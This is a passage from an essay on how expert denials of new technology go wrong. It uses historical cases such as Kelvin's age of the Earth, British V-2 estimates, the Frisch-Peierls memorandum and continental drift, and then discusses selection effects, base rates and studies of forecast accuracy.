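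The Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated in January 1941 that a trip to the Moon and back would take a million tons of rocket for every pound of payload. Clarke, writing in 1962, put the right figure at very roughly one ton per pound. He found no fault with Campbell's mathematics. The error came from the flight Campbell chose to analyse, in which the rocket followed a wasteful path and accelerated too gently. A rocket pushing straight up near the ground loses about 9.8 metres a second of speed to gravity every second, so a slow climb burns most of the fuel just holding the rocket up.

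A rocket's weight grows exponentially with the speed it must reach, so an error in the speed produces a much larger error in the weight. Clarke's figure gives about e^7.7 pounds of rocket per pound of payload, and Campbell's gives about e^21.5. Campbell overestimated the exponent by a factor of less than three, which made his rocket about a million times too heavy.

Other people had already planned a better flight. *Rocket Ship Plans*, a 1938 newspaper report, describes a British scheme for a three-stage, 5,000-ton Moon ship with a 20-ton cabin, or 250 tons of ship for each ton of cabin. The Apollo missions later needed between 500 and 600 tons for each ton of capsule they brought home. The British estimate was therefore too low by a factor of about two, a much smaller error than the professor's estimate, which was too high by a factor of millions.

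### Cherwell and the sixty-ton rocket

In the spring of 1943 British intelligence had several reports that Germany was testing a long-range rocket at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. The War Office consulted specialists, including Alwyn Crow, who ran rocket development at the Ministry of Supply. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the official British history, the resulting paper predicted a missile 95 feet long that would need a launcher about 100 yards long. The figures seem to have been based on a solid propellant, but the paper did not mention this assumption.

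In June, aircraft photographed objects at Peenemünde that seemed to be about 38 feet long and 7 feet across. A cylinder of that size filled with cordite, the solid propellant in British rockets, would weigh roughly 66 tons before adding any steel (about 41 cubic metres at about 1.6 tons each). Official estimates that month ran from 60 to 100 tons. Even people who were sure that the rocket existed got its weight wrong. *An extract from Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets* (The National Archives, 1943) ruled out a German hoax but put the weight at 40 to 80 tons. The V-2 weighed 12.5 tons at launch and carried a warhead of nearly a ton, according to Perring, a deputy director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment.

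*Rocket Propulsion* (Gatland, 1944), published in a British hobby magazine that July, explained the design that the denials had overlooked, the liquid-fuel rocket. A powder rocket burns its fuel where it is stored, so the whole casing has to withstand the heat and pressure. A liquid-fuel rocket keeps its fuel in separate tanks and feeds it to a small chamber, so only the chamber has to be that strong.

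On 29 June 1943 Cherwell told ministers why he doubted that the Germans were building a rocket. He could not believe they would spend their effort on something so unwieldy, and suspected a hoax to hide a real weapon, possibly a flying bomb. In October he still expected the rocket to prove "a mare's nest". According to the official history, his objections rested on a rocket of about sixty tons. That weight followed from the specialists' assumption about fuel. Cherwell was right that the Germans were not building a rocket that heavy, and right to suspect a flying bomb, but he wrongly treated his doubts about a sixty-ton rocket as reasons to doubt any German rocket.

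The same weight also caused exaggerated fear, because it seemed to allow a ten-ton warhead. The Ministry of Home Security calculated that one such rocket an hour could in theory kill 108,000 people in a month. By early autumn officials had plans to move 100,000 Londoners to safer areas.

There were clues to the real design. One prisoner said the fuel was alcohol, but nobody had a good reason to believe him over the others. In August 1943 Duncan Sandys, the junior minister in charge of the inquiry, told ministers that a mysterious building at Watten, in northern France, looked designed to handle large quantities of liquid (*Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development*). The Germans had planned a liquid-oxygen plant there. Yet in the same report Sandys explained a range of 200 miles by supposing a new fuel with a very high energy content. *Flying Bombs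 and Rockets*, from the official history of the Royal Air Force, records that scientists thought such a fuel would need at least twice the energy of cordite.

According to The Independent's *Obituary* of the engineer Geoffrey Gollin, a Shell team under Isaac Lubbock was already testing a full-scale liquid-fuel rocket called "Lizzy" by 1942. They tested it near Horsham, at a station belonging to Crow's own ministry, the Ministry of Supply. On a visit to the United States in late summer 1943, Lubbock learned that a pump could force the liquids into the chamber, replacing heavy bottles of compressed air. This was the part his design had lacked, and within days of returning to Britain he sketched a rocket of the size in the photographs. Ten members of an eleven-man committee then agreed, with Crow dissenting, that a single-stage rocket of that size could carry at least a ton for 200 miles.

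Crow recalled in *The Rocket as a Weapon of War in the British Forces* (1947) that the War Office had asked in 1935 for a programme based on cordite, and that his designers had rejected liquid fuel "to avoid complexity of design" and to save money. Cordite was a sensible choice for the first job, which was to match a 3-inch anti-aircraft gun. By the end of 1940 Britain had three proven rocket motors, none more than 5 inches across. A choice made for small, cheap rockets thus shaped what the specialists thought possible for a large one. Crow also told his audience that British work on liquid fuel had made it possible to assess the German weapons, which overstates how well the specialists assessed them in 1943.

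The misconceptions lasted until August 1944, when investigators reviewed the evidence on the assumption that the rocket carried liquid oxygen. This cleared up most of them, according to *The Long-Range Rocket*, a later chapter of the official history. On 10 August the physicist R. V. Jones, of Air Ministry intelligence, reported that the rocket weighed about twelve tons in total, with a warhead of about one ton. The first V-2 to hit London fell on Chiswick on 8 September and killed three people.

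Newcomb had asked for a new metal or a new force, and the British scientists of 1943 imagined a new fuel. In both cases the solution was a different arrangement of existing materials. An expert who says "we would need a substance that doesn't exist" may be describing what his own design would need.

### What to ask about the designs

Asking which designs the expert examined often settles a good deal, because it turns "no rocket" into "no cordite rocket". The answer should include fixed quantities as well as types of machine: Newcomb held the speed constant, and Campbell the path. Anything that the expert kept fixed for convenience is something an inventor can change. It also matters who chose the designs and for what purpose. The War Office picked cordite in order to shoot down aircraft, and Bickerton may have picked a gun because Jules Verne had. (People have repeated results about one kind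 of AI system, from perceptrons to language models, as verdicts on machines in general.)

An expert may also have an argument that covers designs nobody has examined, and Newcomb sometimes did. Congress had paid for a party to go to Texas and try to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Newcomb answered in 1901 that rain on dry land requires a current of moist air from somewhere else, and that diverting one is like changing the course of the Gulf Stream. His argument applies to any number of bombs in any arrangement. In 1903 he dismissed a balloon made by pumping the air out of a thin, hollow shell, because no known material could resist the pressure. Engineers later calculated that even a uniform sphere of diamond light enough to float would buckle, whatever its size, because the radius cancels out. The calculation rules out every uniform sphere but not a shell with a honeycomb inside,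 so someone who relies on the denial can see exactly which designs it covers.

If the expert has no such argument, the denial rests only on a search through known designs, and an outsider can check how complete that search was by looking for people working on other ones. Chanute, Goddard and Lubbock were not hard to find. Their work showed that the experts' lists had gaps, but it could not show that the missing designs would succeed, since the rainmakers in Texas were also hard at work and they failed.

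## Denials built on a calculation with something missing

An expert can examine the right design, do the arithmetic correctly, and still reach a false conclusion because the model leaves out a process or uses a wrong value. Outsiders find such mistakes hard to notice because the answer comes with a formula and often a margin of error. The best-documented example is a physicist's calculation that the Earth could not be as old as geologists thought.

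### Kelvin's cooling Earth

In the mid-nineteenth century, many British geologists treated the Earth's past as unlimited. William Thomson, the physicist who later became Lord Kelvin, objected that a planet that keeps losing heat cannot have been losing it forever. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862) he calculated how long the Earth had been cooling. He assumed that it began as solid rock at one high temperature, that its surface cooled almost immediately, and that heat then escaped from the inside by conduction alone. At first, the temperature just below the surface would rise steeply with depth. This rise would become gentler as the cooled layer thickened, so he could calculate the Earth's age from how steep it is now.

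If V is the difference between the starting temperature and the surface temperature, κ measures how quickly rock evens out differences in temperature, and t is the time since cooling began, the temperature near the surface rises with depth at the rate

G = V / √(πκt), which gives t = V² / (πκG²)

Kelvin took V as 7,000°F and G as 1°F for every 50 feet of depth. From measurements near Edinburgh, he took κ as 400 square feet a year. Then

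t = (7,000 × 50)² / (3.1416 × 400) ≈ 97 million years

Kelvin published an estimate of 98 million years for the age of the Earth. He admitted that he knew little about how very hot rock conducts heat, so he allowed a range of 20 to 400 million years.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin's measurements don't explain his error, because his formula still gives between 24 and 96 million years with the best modern values, according to American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007).

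John Perry, an engineer and former assistant of Kelvin's, found the real problem in 1894. He tried to persuade Kelvin privately, failed, and published in *Nature* in 1895. In Kelvin's model, conduction draws heat from only the outermost hundred kilometres, roughly, in 100 million years. Perry supposed instead that only a thin outer lid was rigid and that the material beneath could flow. Hot material would then rise and cooler material would sink (convection), so heat from the whole interior would help keep the surface layers warm.

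Kelvin's own values show how much difference this makes. His gradient is about 36°C per kilometre, so the bottom of a lid 50 kilometres thick would now be at about 1,800°C. The interior started at about 3,900°C. If it stays well mixed, and each cubic metre of it holds as much heat as a cubic metre of the lid, its temperature T falls at the rate

dT/dt = −3κT / (RL)

where R is the Earth's radius and L the thickness of the lid. The time needed to cool from 3,900 to 1,800 degrees is therefore

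t = (RL / 3κ) × ln(3,900 / 1,800) ≈ 2.9 billion × 0.77 ≈ 2.2 billion years

Perry changed one assumption and likewise found that the measured gradients fitted any age up to 2 or 3 billion years, more than twenty times the earlier estimate.

Kelvin replied in a letter, printed in Scientific American as *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* (1895). Perry had also suggested that rock might conduct heat better when hot. Kelvin tested this on slate and sandstone, started on granite, and cited a colleague's results for five other materials. Hardly any conducted better when hot, and several conducted much worse, so Kelvin was right to reject the idea. He then used new measurements of melting points to lower his own estimate of the Earth's age to about 24 million years. He also conceded that a sudden jump in conductivity a short way down "would greatly prolong the time of cooling". A flowing interior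 has the same effect as such a jump, but Kelvin discussed only the conductivity of solid rock.

Kelvin thought he had a good reason to rule out flow inside the Earth, because the tides showed that the planet as a whole was more rigid than glass. But a tide pulls one way for only a few hours, and Perry was asking about a billion years. Perry reminded him of cobbler's wax, which Kelvin used in one of his favourite demonstrations. Kelvin would float corks on water, cover them with a layer of the wax and put bullets on top. Nothing seemed to happen, but after a year the corks had risen through the wax and the bullets had sunk to the bottom. His own demonstration showed that a material can behave as a solid over a few hours and still flow over a year. He could have asked whether any measurement showed that rock was different, and none did.

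### Why radioactivity was not the missing piece

In the usual version of this story, Kelvin misjudged the Earth's age because he did not know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. Rutherford helped spread this version in a 1904 lecture. With Kelvin in the audience, he tactfully said that Kelvin had limited the Earth's age provided that nobody discovered a new source of heat, and that radium was such a source.

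However, England, Molnar and Richter found in *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* (2007) that adding the known radioactivity to Kelvin's calculation does not overturn its conclusion. Radioactivity produces heat throughout the mantle, the 2,900 kilometres of rock below the crust, but conduction would have had time to bring up only the heat from the top hundred kilometres. That layer is about 5% of the mantle's volume. Radioactivity supplies about half of the heat now leaving the Earth, so if it were spread evenly through the mantle, the layer would supply about 2.5% of the flow. Including this heat changes Kelvin's age by only about 5%.

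Radioactivity did provide the dating methods that proved Kelvin wrong. He also made a famous error about the Sun, because his calculation left out nuclear fusion, its actual source of energy. He calculated that the Sun could have shone for at most about 100 million years on the energy released as its matter fell together. His results for the Earth and the Sun roughly agreed, though each calculation left out something different. In 1895 he quoted with approval the geologist Clarence King's opinion that this agreement put the burden of proof on anyone who believed in a "vaguely vast age".

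Geologists' estimates also seemed to confirm Kelvin's figure of 100 million years. *The Triumph of Limited Time*, a chapter of J. D. Burchfield's 1975 book on the dispute, counts perhaps twenty independent calculations of the Earth's age between 1870 and 1900. About half came from geologists, who typically divided the thickness of sedimentary rock by the rate at which sediment builds up. They had to guess several of the quantities, and they mostly chose values that kept the result within Kelvin's limit. Their agreement therefore added much less support than twenty separate estimates normally would.

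Kelvin was right that the Earth has a finite age and that physics can help to determine it. By the end of the century geologists had accepted both points. (Some of their own figures were further off than his.)

### How much uranium a bomb needs

A chain reaction of the kind Szilard imagined needs a large enough lump of material, because neutrons near the surface escape. The *critical mass* is the amount at which fission produces neutrons as fast as they are lost. In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated it at about 40 tonnes of uranium oxide, or about 12 tonnes with a shell to reflect neutrons back. No aircraft could have carried such a bomb. Physicists also knew that uranium-238, the most common isotope in natural uranium, absorbs too many neutrons for natural uranium to explode. These were good arguments against a bomb made of natural uranium.

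Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees from the Nazis, were working at the University of Birmingham early in 1940 when Frisch asked Peierls what would happen if someone had a large piece of pure uranium-235, the rare isotope that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium (Reed, 2025, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). Peierls had recently published a formula for the critical mass but had not put any numbers into it. The two men now did this in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940).

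They first needed the average distance that a neutron travels before it splits a nucleus. This is 1/(nσ), where n is the number of atoms per cubic centimetre and σ is the *cross-section*, the effective size of the target each nucleus presents. At a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, n is about 3.8 × 10²². They assumed that σ was 10⁻²³ square centimetres:

distance = 1 / (3.8 × 10²² × 10⁻²³) ≈ 2.6 cm

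critical radius = 0.8 × 2.6 ≈ 2.1 cm

critical mass = 15 × (4/3)π × 2.1³ ≈ 600 grams

Nobody had measured that cross-section for fast neutrons. Frisch and Peierls argued from theory that almost every collision would cause fission, so they chose a value about eight times too large. Because the mass depends on the cube of the radius, correcting this alone would multiply their answer by more than 500, to about 300 kilograms. Reed gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms. They had also assumed too low a density and ignored neutrons that bounce off nuclei without splitting them, which keeps neutrons in the lump for longer. These two errors raised the estimate, partly offsetting the first.

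Historians disagree about whether Frisch and Peierls should have known better. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) calls both the large cross-section and the neglect of scattering physically wrong, and says the cross-section was twenty times the value known in 1940. In *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, Pearson (2024) says the value they chose was not unreasonable at the time.

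The memorandum's main conclusion held even though its estimate of the critical mass was too low by a factor of about 77, because a bomber could carry either 600 grams or 46 kilograms. The error mattered more for production time. At the rate of 100 grams a day that Frisch and Peierls imagined, 600 grams would take six days to produce and 46 kilograms would take fifteen months. Other physicists soon corrected the estimate. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) records that a British government committee put the critical mass at between 9 and 43 kilograms in the summer of 1941, and that an American memorandum of March 1943 put it at 30 kilograms, plus or minus 15.

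### Heisenberg at Farm Hall

On 6 August 1945, ten German scientists held by the British at Farm Hall, a country house with hidden microphones, heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent of them, did not believe it. In the transcripts that Bernstein and Cassidy edited in *Bomb Apologetics* (1995), he suggests that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities. He thought the Americans could have ten tons of slightly enriched uranium, but not ten tons of pure uranium-235. Otto Hahn, the chemist who had helped discover fission, asked why Heisenberg used to say that a bomb needed 50 kilograms and now said two tons. Heisenberg did not want to commit himself, but later that night he told Hahn that he had never worked out the amount because he had never believed that anyone could get the pure isotope.

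He then gave Hahn a rough calculation. A big explosion takes about eighty doublings in the number of neutrons, and Heisenberg thought that a neutron travelled about 6 centimetres between one fission and the next. It sets off in a random direction each time, so after eighty steps it has typically moved 6 × √80, or about 54 centimetres. He concluded that the ball needed a radius of 54 centimetres and would weigh about a ton. (Bernstein and Cassidy point out that it would weigh thirteen.)

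The ball can be much smaller than this, because the descendants of a single neutron don't have to stay inside it for all eighty steps. If every fission releases two neutrons, nearly half of all the neutrons can escape and the number inside will still grow. The radius therefore needs to be closer to one step than to nine, and a ball nine times too wide is about 700 times too heavy. On 14 August Heisenberg gave his fellow prisoners a lecture in which he presented a proper theory and a critical radius of 6.2 centimetres, which corresponds to less than 20 kilograms. The correction had taken him about a week, though by then he also knew that the bomb had to be small enough to fit inside an aircraft.

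Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, argue that the 54 centimetres were a simplification for a chemist, and that Heisenberg could have derived the right formula from his own 1939–40 report on reactors. Bernstein and Cassidy find no convincing evidence that he did so during the war. A 1942 German army report put the amount at 10 to 100 kilograms, so a figure in tons did not mislead the German project as a whole.

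Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, says that Heisenberg thought a bomb possible in principle but beyond Germany's means during the war, and probably beyond its enemies' too. In GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, Heisenberg recalls that about a year earlier someone at the Foreign Office told him the Americans had threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. He was asked whether this was possible and answered no "with complete conviction". The size of the factory needed to make a bomb depends on how much uranium-235 the bomb requires. If Heisenberg really had never worked that out, his conviction about the factory rested on a number he did not have but could have calculated in a week.

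### The lithium that was supposed to do nothing

On 1 March 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. The designers' calculation had implicitly ruled out such a yield by in effect setting one contribution to zero, though nobody had announced that it was impossible.

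The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. When a neutron splits lithium-6, it produces tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, which fuses readily with deuterium. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers assumed would contribute nothing. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into helium and tritium, with a neutron left over. This gave the bomb far more tritium than the designers had allowed for. The extra fusion also released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel.

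The same bookkeeping that works for Rutherford's protons shows that this reaction is possible. In atomic mass units:

before: 7.01600 (lithium-7) + 1.00866 (neutron) = 8.02466

after: 4.00260 (helium) + 3.01605 (tritium) + 1.00866 (neutron) = 8.02731

The products are 0.00265 atomic mass units heavier, so the neutron must supply at least 2.5 MeV. Slow neutrons cannot do this, but the neutrons from fusing deuterium and tritium carry about 14 MeV. The designers could therefore have calculated that lithium-7 might react. To find out how often it did, they had to measure the reaction with fast neutrons, and by the usual account the laboratory's measurements had missed it.

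Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September. Later in March the Americans fired a bomb containing ordinary lithium, which is more than 92% lithium-7. They had originally expected 4 megatons from it and got 11. Leaving something out can also make a prediction too high, as it did in April, when a bomb of a different design produced about a tenth of the roughly one megaton expected.

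### Jeffreys and the drifting continents

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and since moved apart. He pointed to coastlines that fitted together, and to matching rocks, fossils and traces of ancient ice on land now separated by oceans. He suggested that the drag of the tides and a slight push towards the equator from the Earth's rotation had moved the continents.

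The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated in the 1920s that both forces were far too weak. He argued that a tidal force strong enough to move continents would stop the Earth's rotation within a year, and that a continent could not plough through the rock of the ocean floor without breaking up. He was right on each point, but to show that continents do not move, he also needed to know that no other force was available and that continents could move only by ploughing through the ocean floor.

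Both assumptions were false. The mantle flows slowly, and continents and ocean floor move together as parts of the same plates, at a few centimetres a year. In the late 1920s, the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that convection in the mantle caused drift. Jeffreys answered in 1931 that the idea was not inherently impossible, but that the right conditions would be something of a fluke. This claim is much weaker than saying drift cannot happen, and it is about as much as his calculations could support.

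Holmes relied on the same process that Perry had used against Kelvin more than thirty years earlier. England and colleagues think geologists, by neglecting Perry, lost a strong argument that continents move.

Jeffreys could have checked how rock behaves over thousands of years by looking at Scandinavia. The land there is still rising, by up to about a centimetre a year, because the ice sheet that weighed it down melted some ten thousand years ago. Rock deep below must be flowing back in. This uplift made it hard to treat the mantle as simply rigid, though it didn't settle whether the flowing rock could also carry a continent.

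The fossils and the traces of ice were also evidence that the continents had moved, regardless of what had moved them. Geologists had accepted the ice ages without agreeing on what caused them. But they demanded a mechanism from Wegener that they did not demand from themselves. To explain the fossils without drift, many proposed land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean, although continental rock is too light to sink that way.

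Still, Wegener gave people good reason to doubt him. He believed that Greenland was moving away from Europe by many metres a year, which is hundreds of times too fast. The force needed to move a continent through slowly flowing rock grows with speed, so his estimate required a force hundreds of times too large. Most geologists changed their minds only in the 1960s, after magnetic surveys showed that the ocean floor was spreading. Jeffreys never accepted continental drift, though he lived until 1989.

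### Checking somebody else's calculation

Someone who can't follow the mathematics can still ask where each number came from and whether anyone measured it under the conditions that matter. Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age narrowed from 20–400 million years to about 24 million because other people had measured how rock melts. Those measurements didn't show whether deep rock flows over a billion years. His first range allowed for errors in his input values, but a mistake in the model itself needs a separate allowance.

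It also helps to ask what evidence the expert has had to explain away. Kelvin had the geologists' long record of slow change, Jeffreys had the fossils, and Heisenberg had Hahn's question about the 50 kilograms. But an observation that doesn't fit is not enough to reject a calculation. In 2011 physicists in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and the main cause turned out to be a badly connected cable. Wegener's evidence was harder to explain away because the fossils, the rocks and the ice would each have needed a separate explanation.

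When a critic changes one assumption and the answer changes tenfold, the original result's credibility depends mostly on that assumption. The critic's replacement may be absurd, so the expert should have a chance to defend the original assumption, but the defence has to address the critic's change. An outsider reading the exchange between Perry and Kelvin could notice, without understanding heat conduction, that Kelvin had thoroughly tested rock's conductivity but not its ability to flow.

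How much an error in a calculation matters depends on how large it can be before the decision changes. Frisch and Peierls could be wrong by a factor of 77 and still be right to warn the British government. The planners of Castle Bravo had to decide how far away people would be safe, and an error of a factor of two and a half was enough to make that decision wrong.

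## Checking how often such denials are right

People retell the stories of Newcomb, Kelvin and Cherwell because these experts were wrong. When an expert correctly says that a machine won't work, there is usually no story to tell. The cases we hear of are therefore not a fair sample, and anyone who has just read them may expect the next confident denial to fail too. This kind of distortion is called a *selection effect*.

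### The same four cases

The cases that Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell share are Rutherford's "moonshine", Fermi's "remote possibility", Wright's fifty years, and the world's surprise at the atomic bomb. In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Michael Aird guessed that the three writers had searched for failures, remembered some from earlier searches, or picked the ones that suited their point from a larger set. In that case, they would be almost as likely to find four failures if experts' technology forecasts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time.

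Suppose experts have made 10,000 such forecasts. At 99% accuracy, 100 of them failed, and at 1% accuracy, 9,900 did. A determined writer can find four failures in either case, so the likelihood ratio is about one. If four forecasts drawn at random had all failed, that would strongly favor the lower accuracy. The chance of that result is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, if experts are right 99% of the time, and 0.99⁴, or 96%, if they are right 1% of the time.

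Aird also wondered whether writers use these murky cases because clear ones are hard to find, though he had not searched. The cases of Newcomb and Campbell suggest otherwise, since both men published their reasoning and were plainly wrong. But people remember them for being wrong, so adding them to the list does not make the sample more representative. The cases do refute the belief that eminent experts are almost certainly right, which Aird suspects many people hold without saying so.

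One commenter replied that you can learn a lot from a small sample. If you have no idea what a jelly baby weighs, weighing one tells you most of what you need. Aird agreed, but said that a sample's representativeness matters more here than its size. The jelly baby should be picked at random, because if somebody hands you the biggest in the packet, you will overestimate what the others weigh.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on a study of sudden jumps in technology, made the better reply that hand-picked cases are still informative if the set they come from is small. If history contains only 100 important technological advances, and nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are two of them, then at least 2% of important advances took almost the whole world by surprise. Aird accepted this and said he should have mentioned it. However, Kokotajlo's figure is the share of successful inventions that surprised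 people, while someone judging a denial needs to know the share of things experts denied that later worked.

### Denials that held

In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposed perpetual motion machines or solutions to three old geometrical problems: doubling the cube, trisecting the angle and squaring the circle. Against perpetual motion, it argued from mechanics that even without friction, a force can produce only an effect equal to its cause. It also cited experience, complaining that in more than seventy years nobody who sent in a solution for squaring the circle had understood the problem. Mathematicians did not prove that the three constructions are impossible with ruler and compass until 1837 and 1882, and physicists formulated the general conservation of energy only in the 1840s. The Academy was right on all four counts well before anyone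 could prove it.

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. The idea was respectable, because physicists had discovered X-rays and radioactivity within the previous eight years, and dozens of scientists soon reported seeing N-rays. They detected the rays by judging whether a faint light had become slightly brighter. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and, in the dark, secretly removed the prism that was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum, but the experimenters kept reading off the spectrum as before.

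Cold fusion took longer to dispose of. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a laboratory bench, by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. Their evidence was heat that they could not otherwise explain. When two deuterium nuclei fuse in the ordinary way, they release about 3.65 MeV on average, and about half of the fusions produce a neutron. One watt is 6.2 × 10¹² MeV a second, so each watt of heat would require

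fusions per second = 6.2 × 10¹² / 3.65 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹²

neutrons per second ≈ 0.85 × 10¹²

That is enough radiation to kill anyone who spent the day beside the apparatus. Fleischmann and Pons reported millions of times fewer neutrons and suggested that an unknown nuclear process was responsible. The calculation could not exclude this, since it covered only the known reactions, just as Rutherford's covered only proton beams. Laboratories such as Caltech, MIT and Harwell in England provided stronger evidence than the calculation when they looked for the effect and did not find it. A team funded by Google tried again for several years and reported in 2019 that it had not found it either.

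The EmDrive is a sealed metal cone full of microwaves. The British engineer Roger Shawyer promoted it from 2001 as an engine that pushes itself along without throwing anything out, which would violate the conservation of momentum. In 2016 a NASA team reported a thrust of 1.2 millinewtons for each kilowatt of power. An engine that kept up this thrust at any speed would also violate the conservation of energy. The power it gains is force times speed, so at 833 kilometres a second it gains

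0.0012 × 833,000 ≈ 1,000 watts

which is all the power going in. Above that speed it would be one of the machines the Academy had refused to look at. A group at the Technical University of Dresden later found that heat was distorting the test equipment, and in 2021 reported no thrust once it had corrected for this.

A valid argument that something is impossible "must ultimately rely on some law of nature", the physicist David Deutsch wrote in *Constructor Theory* (2012). He thought the old disputes about aeroplanes and nuclear power had rested on intuition instead. This is a little unfair to the people who lost them, because Newcomb's geometry was sound and Kelvin reasoned from the laws of heat. But Newcomb also assumed a fixed speed and Kelvin a rigid Earth, and neither assumption followed from those laws. The argument from conservation of momentum against the EmDrive needs no such assumption,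 because the law applies whatever is inside the cone.

N-rays and cold fusion failed mainly for another reason, which is that somebody could go and look. Blondlot and the Utah chemists said that an effect was already happening in their apparatus. In 1933 there was no chain reaction in anybody's apparatus to test. Experts who reject a reported result are therefore doing an easier job than experts who reject an invention that nobody has tried to build, and success at the first says little about the second. (These denials are also famous, so the selection effect applies to them too.)

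### A thousand proposals

Both kinds of story leave out the *base rate*, the share of claims of a given kind that turn out to be true. As an invented example, suppose that inventors make 1,000 proposals, of which 5% are feasible, and that experts deny 98% of the infeasible ones and 40% of the feasible ones.

| | Feasible | Infeasible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts deny | 20 | 931 | 951 |
| Experts do not deny | 30 | 19 | 49 |
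| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 951 proposals that experts deny, 20 are feasible:

20 / 951 ≈ 2.1%

So a denial is right about 98% of the time, although the experts missed 20 of the 50 inventions that worked. A collection of expert blunders would include those 20 and leave out the 931 correct denials. Kokotajlo's argument concerns how often experts miss inventions that work, which is 20 in 50 here. Even if the argument is entirely correct, the next denied proposal could still have only a one in fifty chance of working.

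The experts also deserve less credit than the 98% suggests. Their denial lowered a proposal's chance of being feasible from 5% to 2%. Someone who rejected all 1,000 proposals without reading them would have been right 95% of the time.

By Clarke's law, eminent scientists are usually right about what is possible and wrong about what is impossible. To test both halves, keep the experts' error rates as they are, count every proposal they do not deny as one they call possible, and change only the base rate:

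| Feasible to begin with | Denied proposals that are feasible | Undenied proposals that are feasible |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 61% |
| 20% | 9% | 88% |
| 50% | 29% | 97% |
| 96% | 91% | over 99% |

Both halves of Clarke's law hold only in the bottom row, where almost everything proposed is feasible. In the top row, even the safer half, that experts are right when they call something possible, fails because they accept 19 infeasible ideas along with 30 feasible ones. Clarke took his examples from ideas that later worked, so the base rate of feasibility among them is 100%.

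Isaac Asimov proposed a correction in the 1970s. He wrote that when the lay public rallies with great fervour around an idea that distinguished elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right. Asimov was joking too, but his version reflects the fact that how often such denials are right depends on which ideas one counts.

Clarke's stories are also a poor guide to when a technology will arrive. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) points out that even Clarke, an optimist, didn't expect superhuman AI until 2080. It suggests that experts can fail to imagine the obstacles to a technology as easily as the routes to it.

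### What researchers have counted

Real percentages would be better than invented ones, but few of the available studies check denials. Most check forecasts that something will happen. These studies are still useful because they give some idea of how often hopeful claims about technology come true.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they called very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and counted an item as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% passed. Business computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes were among the best-rated items, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the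 worst.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, though it is not quite clear what they meant. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied forecasting for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found a second list in the same book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities on which the two would have bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Odds of 5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 83%, so they must have given everything on the main list a higher probability than that.

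Someone who denied all 100 items would have been right on about 55 of them without knowing any engineering, but would have done badly on computers. Albright's summary, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), reports that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. He suggested that this field was easier to predict because the steady fall in the cost of computing was already visible in 1967.

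*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found the same pattern in 81 statements about the year 2020, taken from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements from 0 to 1, with four to ten of them judging each. A statement counted as true if anyone in the world had a tested system, was selling one, or was using one even experimentally. The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for statements about sensing, networks and other information technologies, and 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection.

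These figures slightly overstate the forecasters' accuracy. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, left out statements too vague to judge and turned "possible, if research goes well" into "will be available". More seriously, they did not count technologies that appeared by 2020 and that nobody had forecast, which they call a profound limitation. They recommend such forecasts to NATO for planning research, and for that purpose it is useful to know that most of the predicted technologies arrive. But a general deciding which threats he can safely ignore needs to know how many technologies appeared without being forecast.

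Their list includes a few denials. One source predicted that by 2020 there would be no laser weapons or electromagnetic guns on ground or air platforms, no battery-driven battlefield vehicles, and no networks able to distribute imagery on the battlefield. The published paper gives no separate scores for these. The prediction about imagery networks was clearly wrong, since soldiers were sharing live video well before 2020. The one about electromagnetic guns was right.

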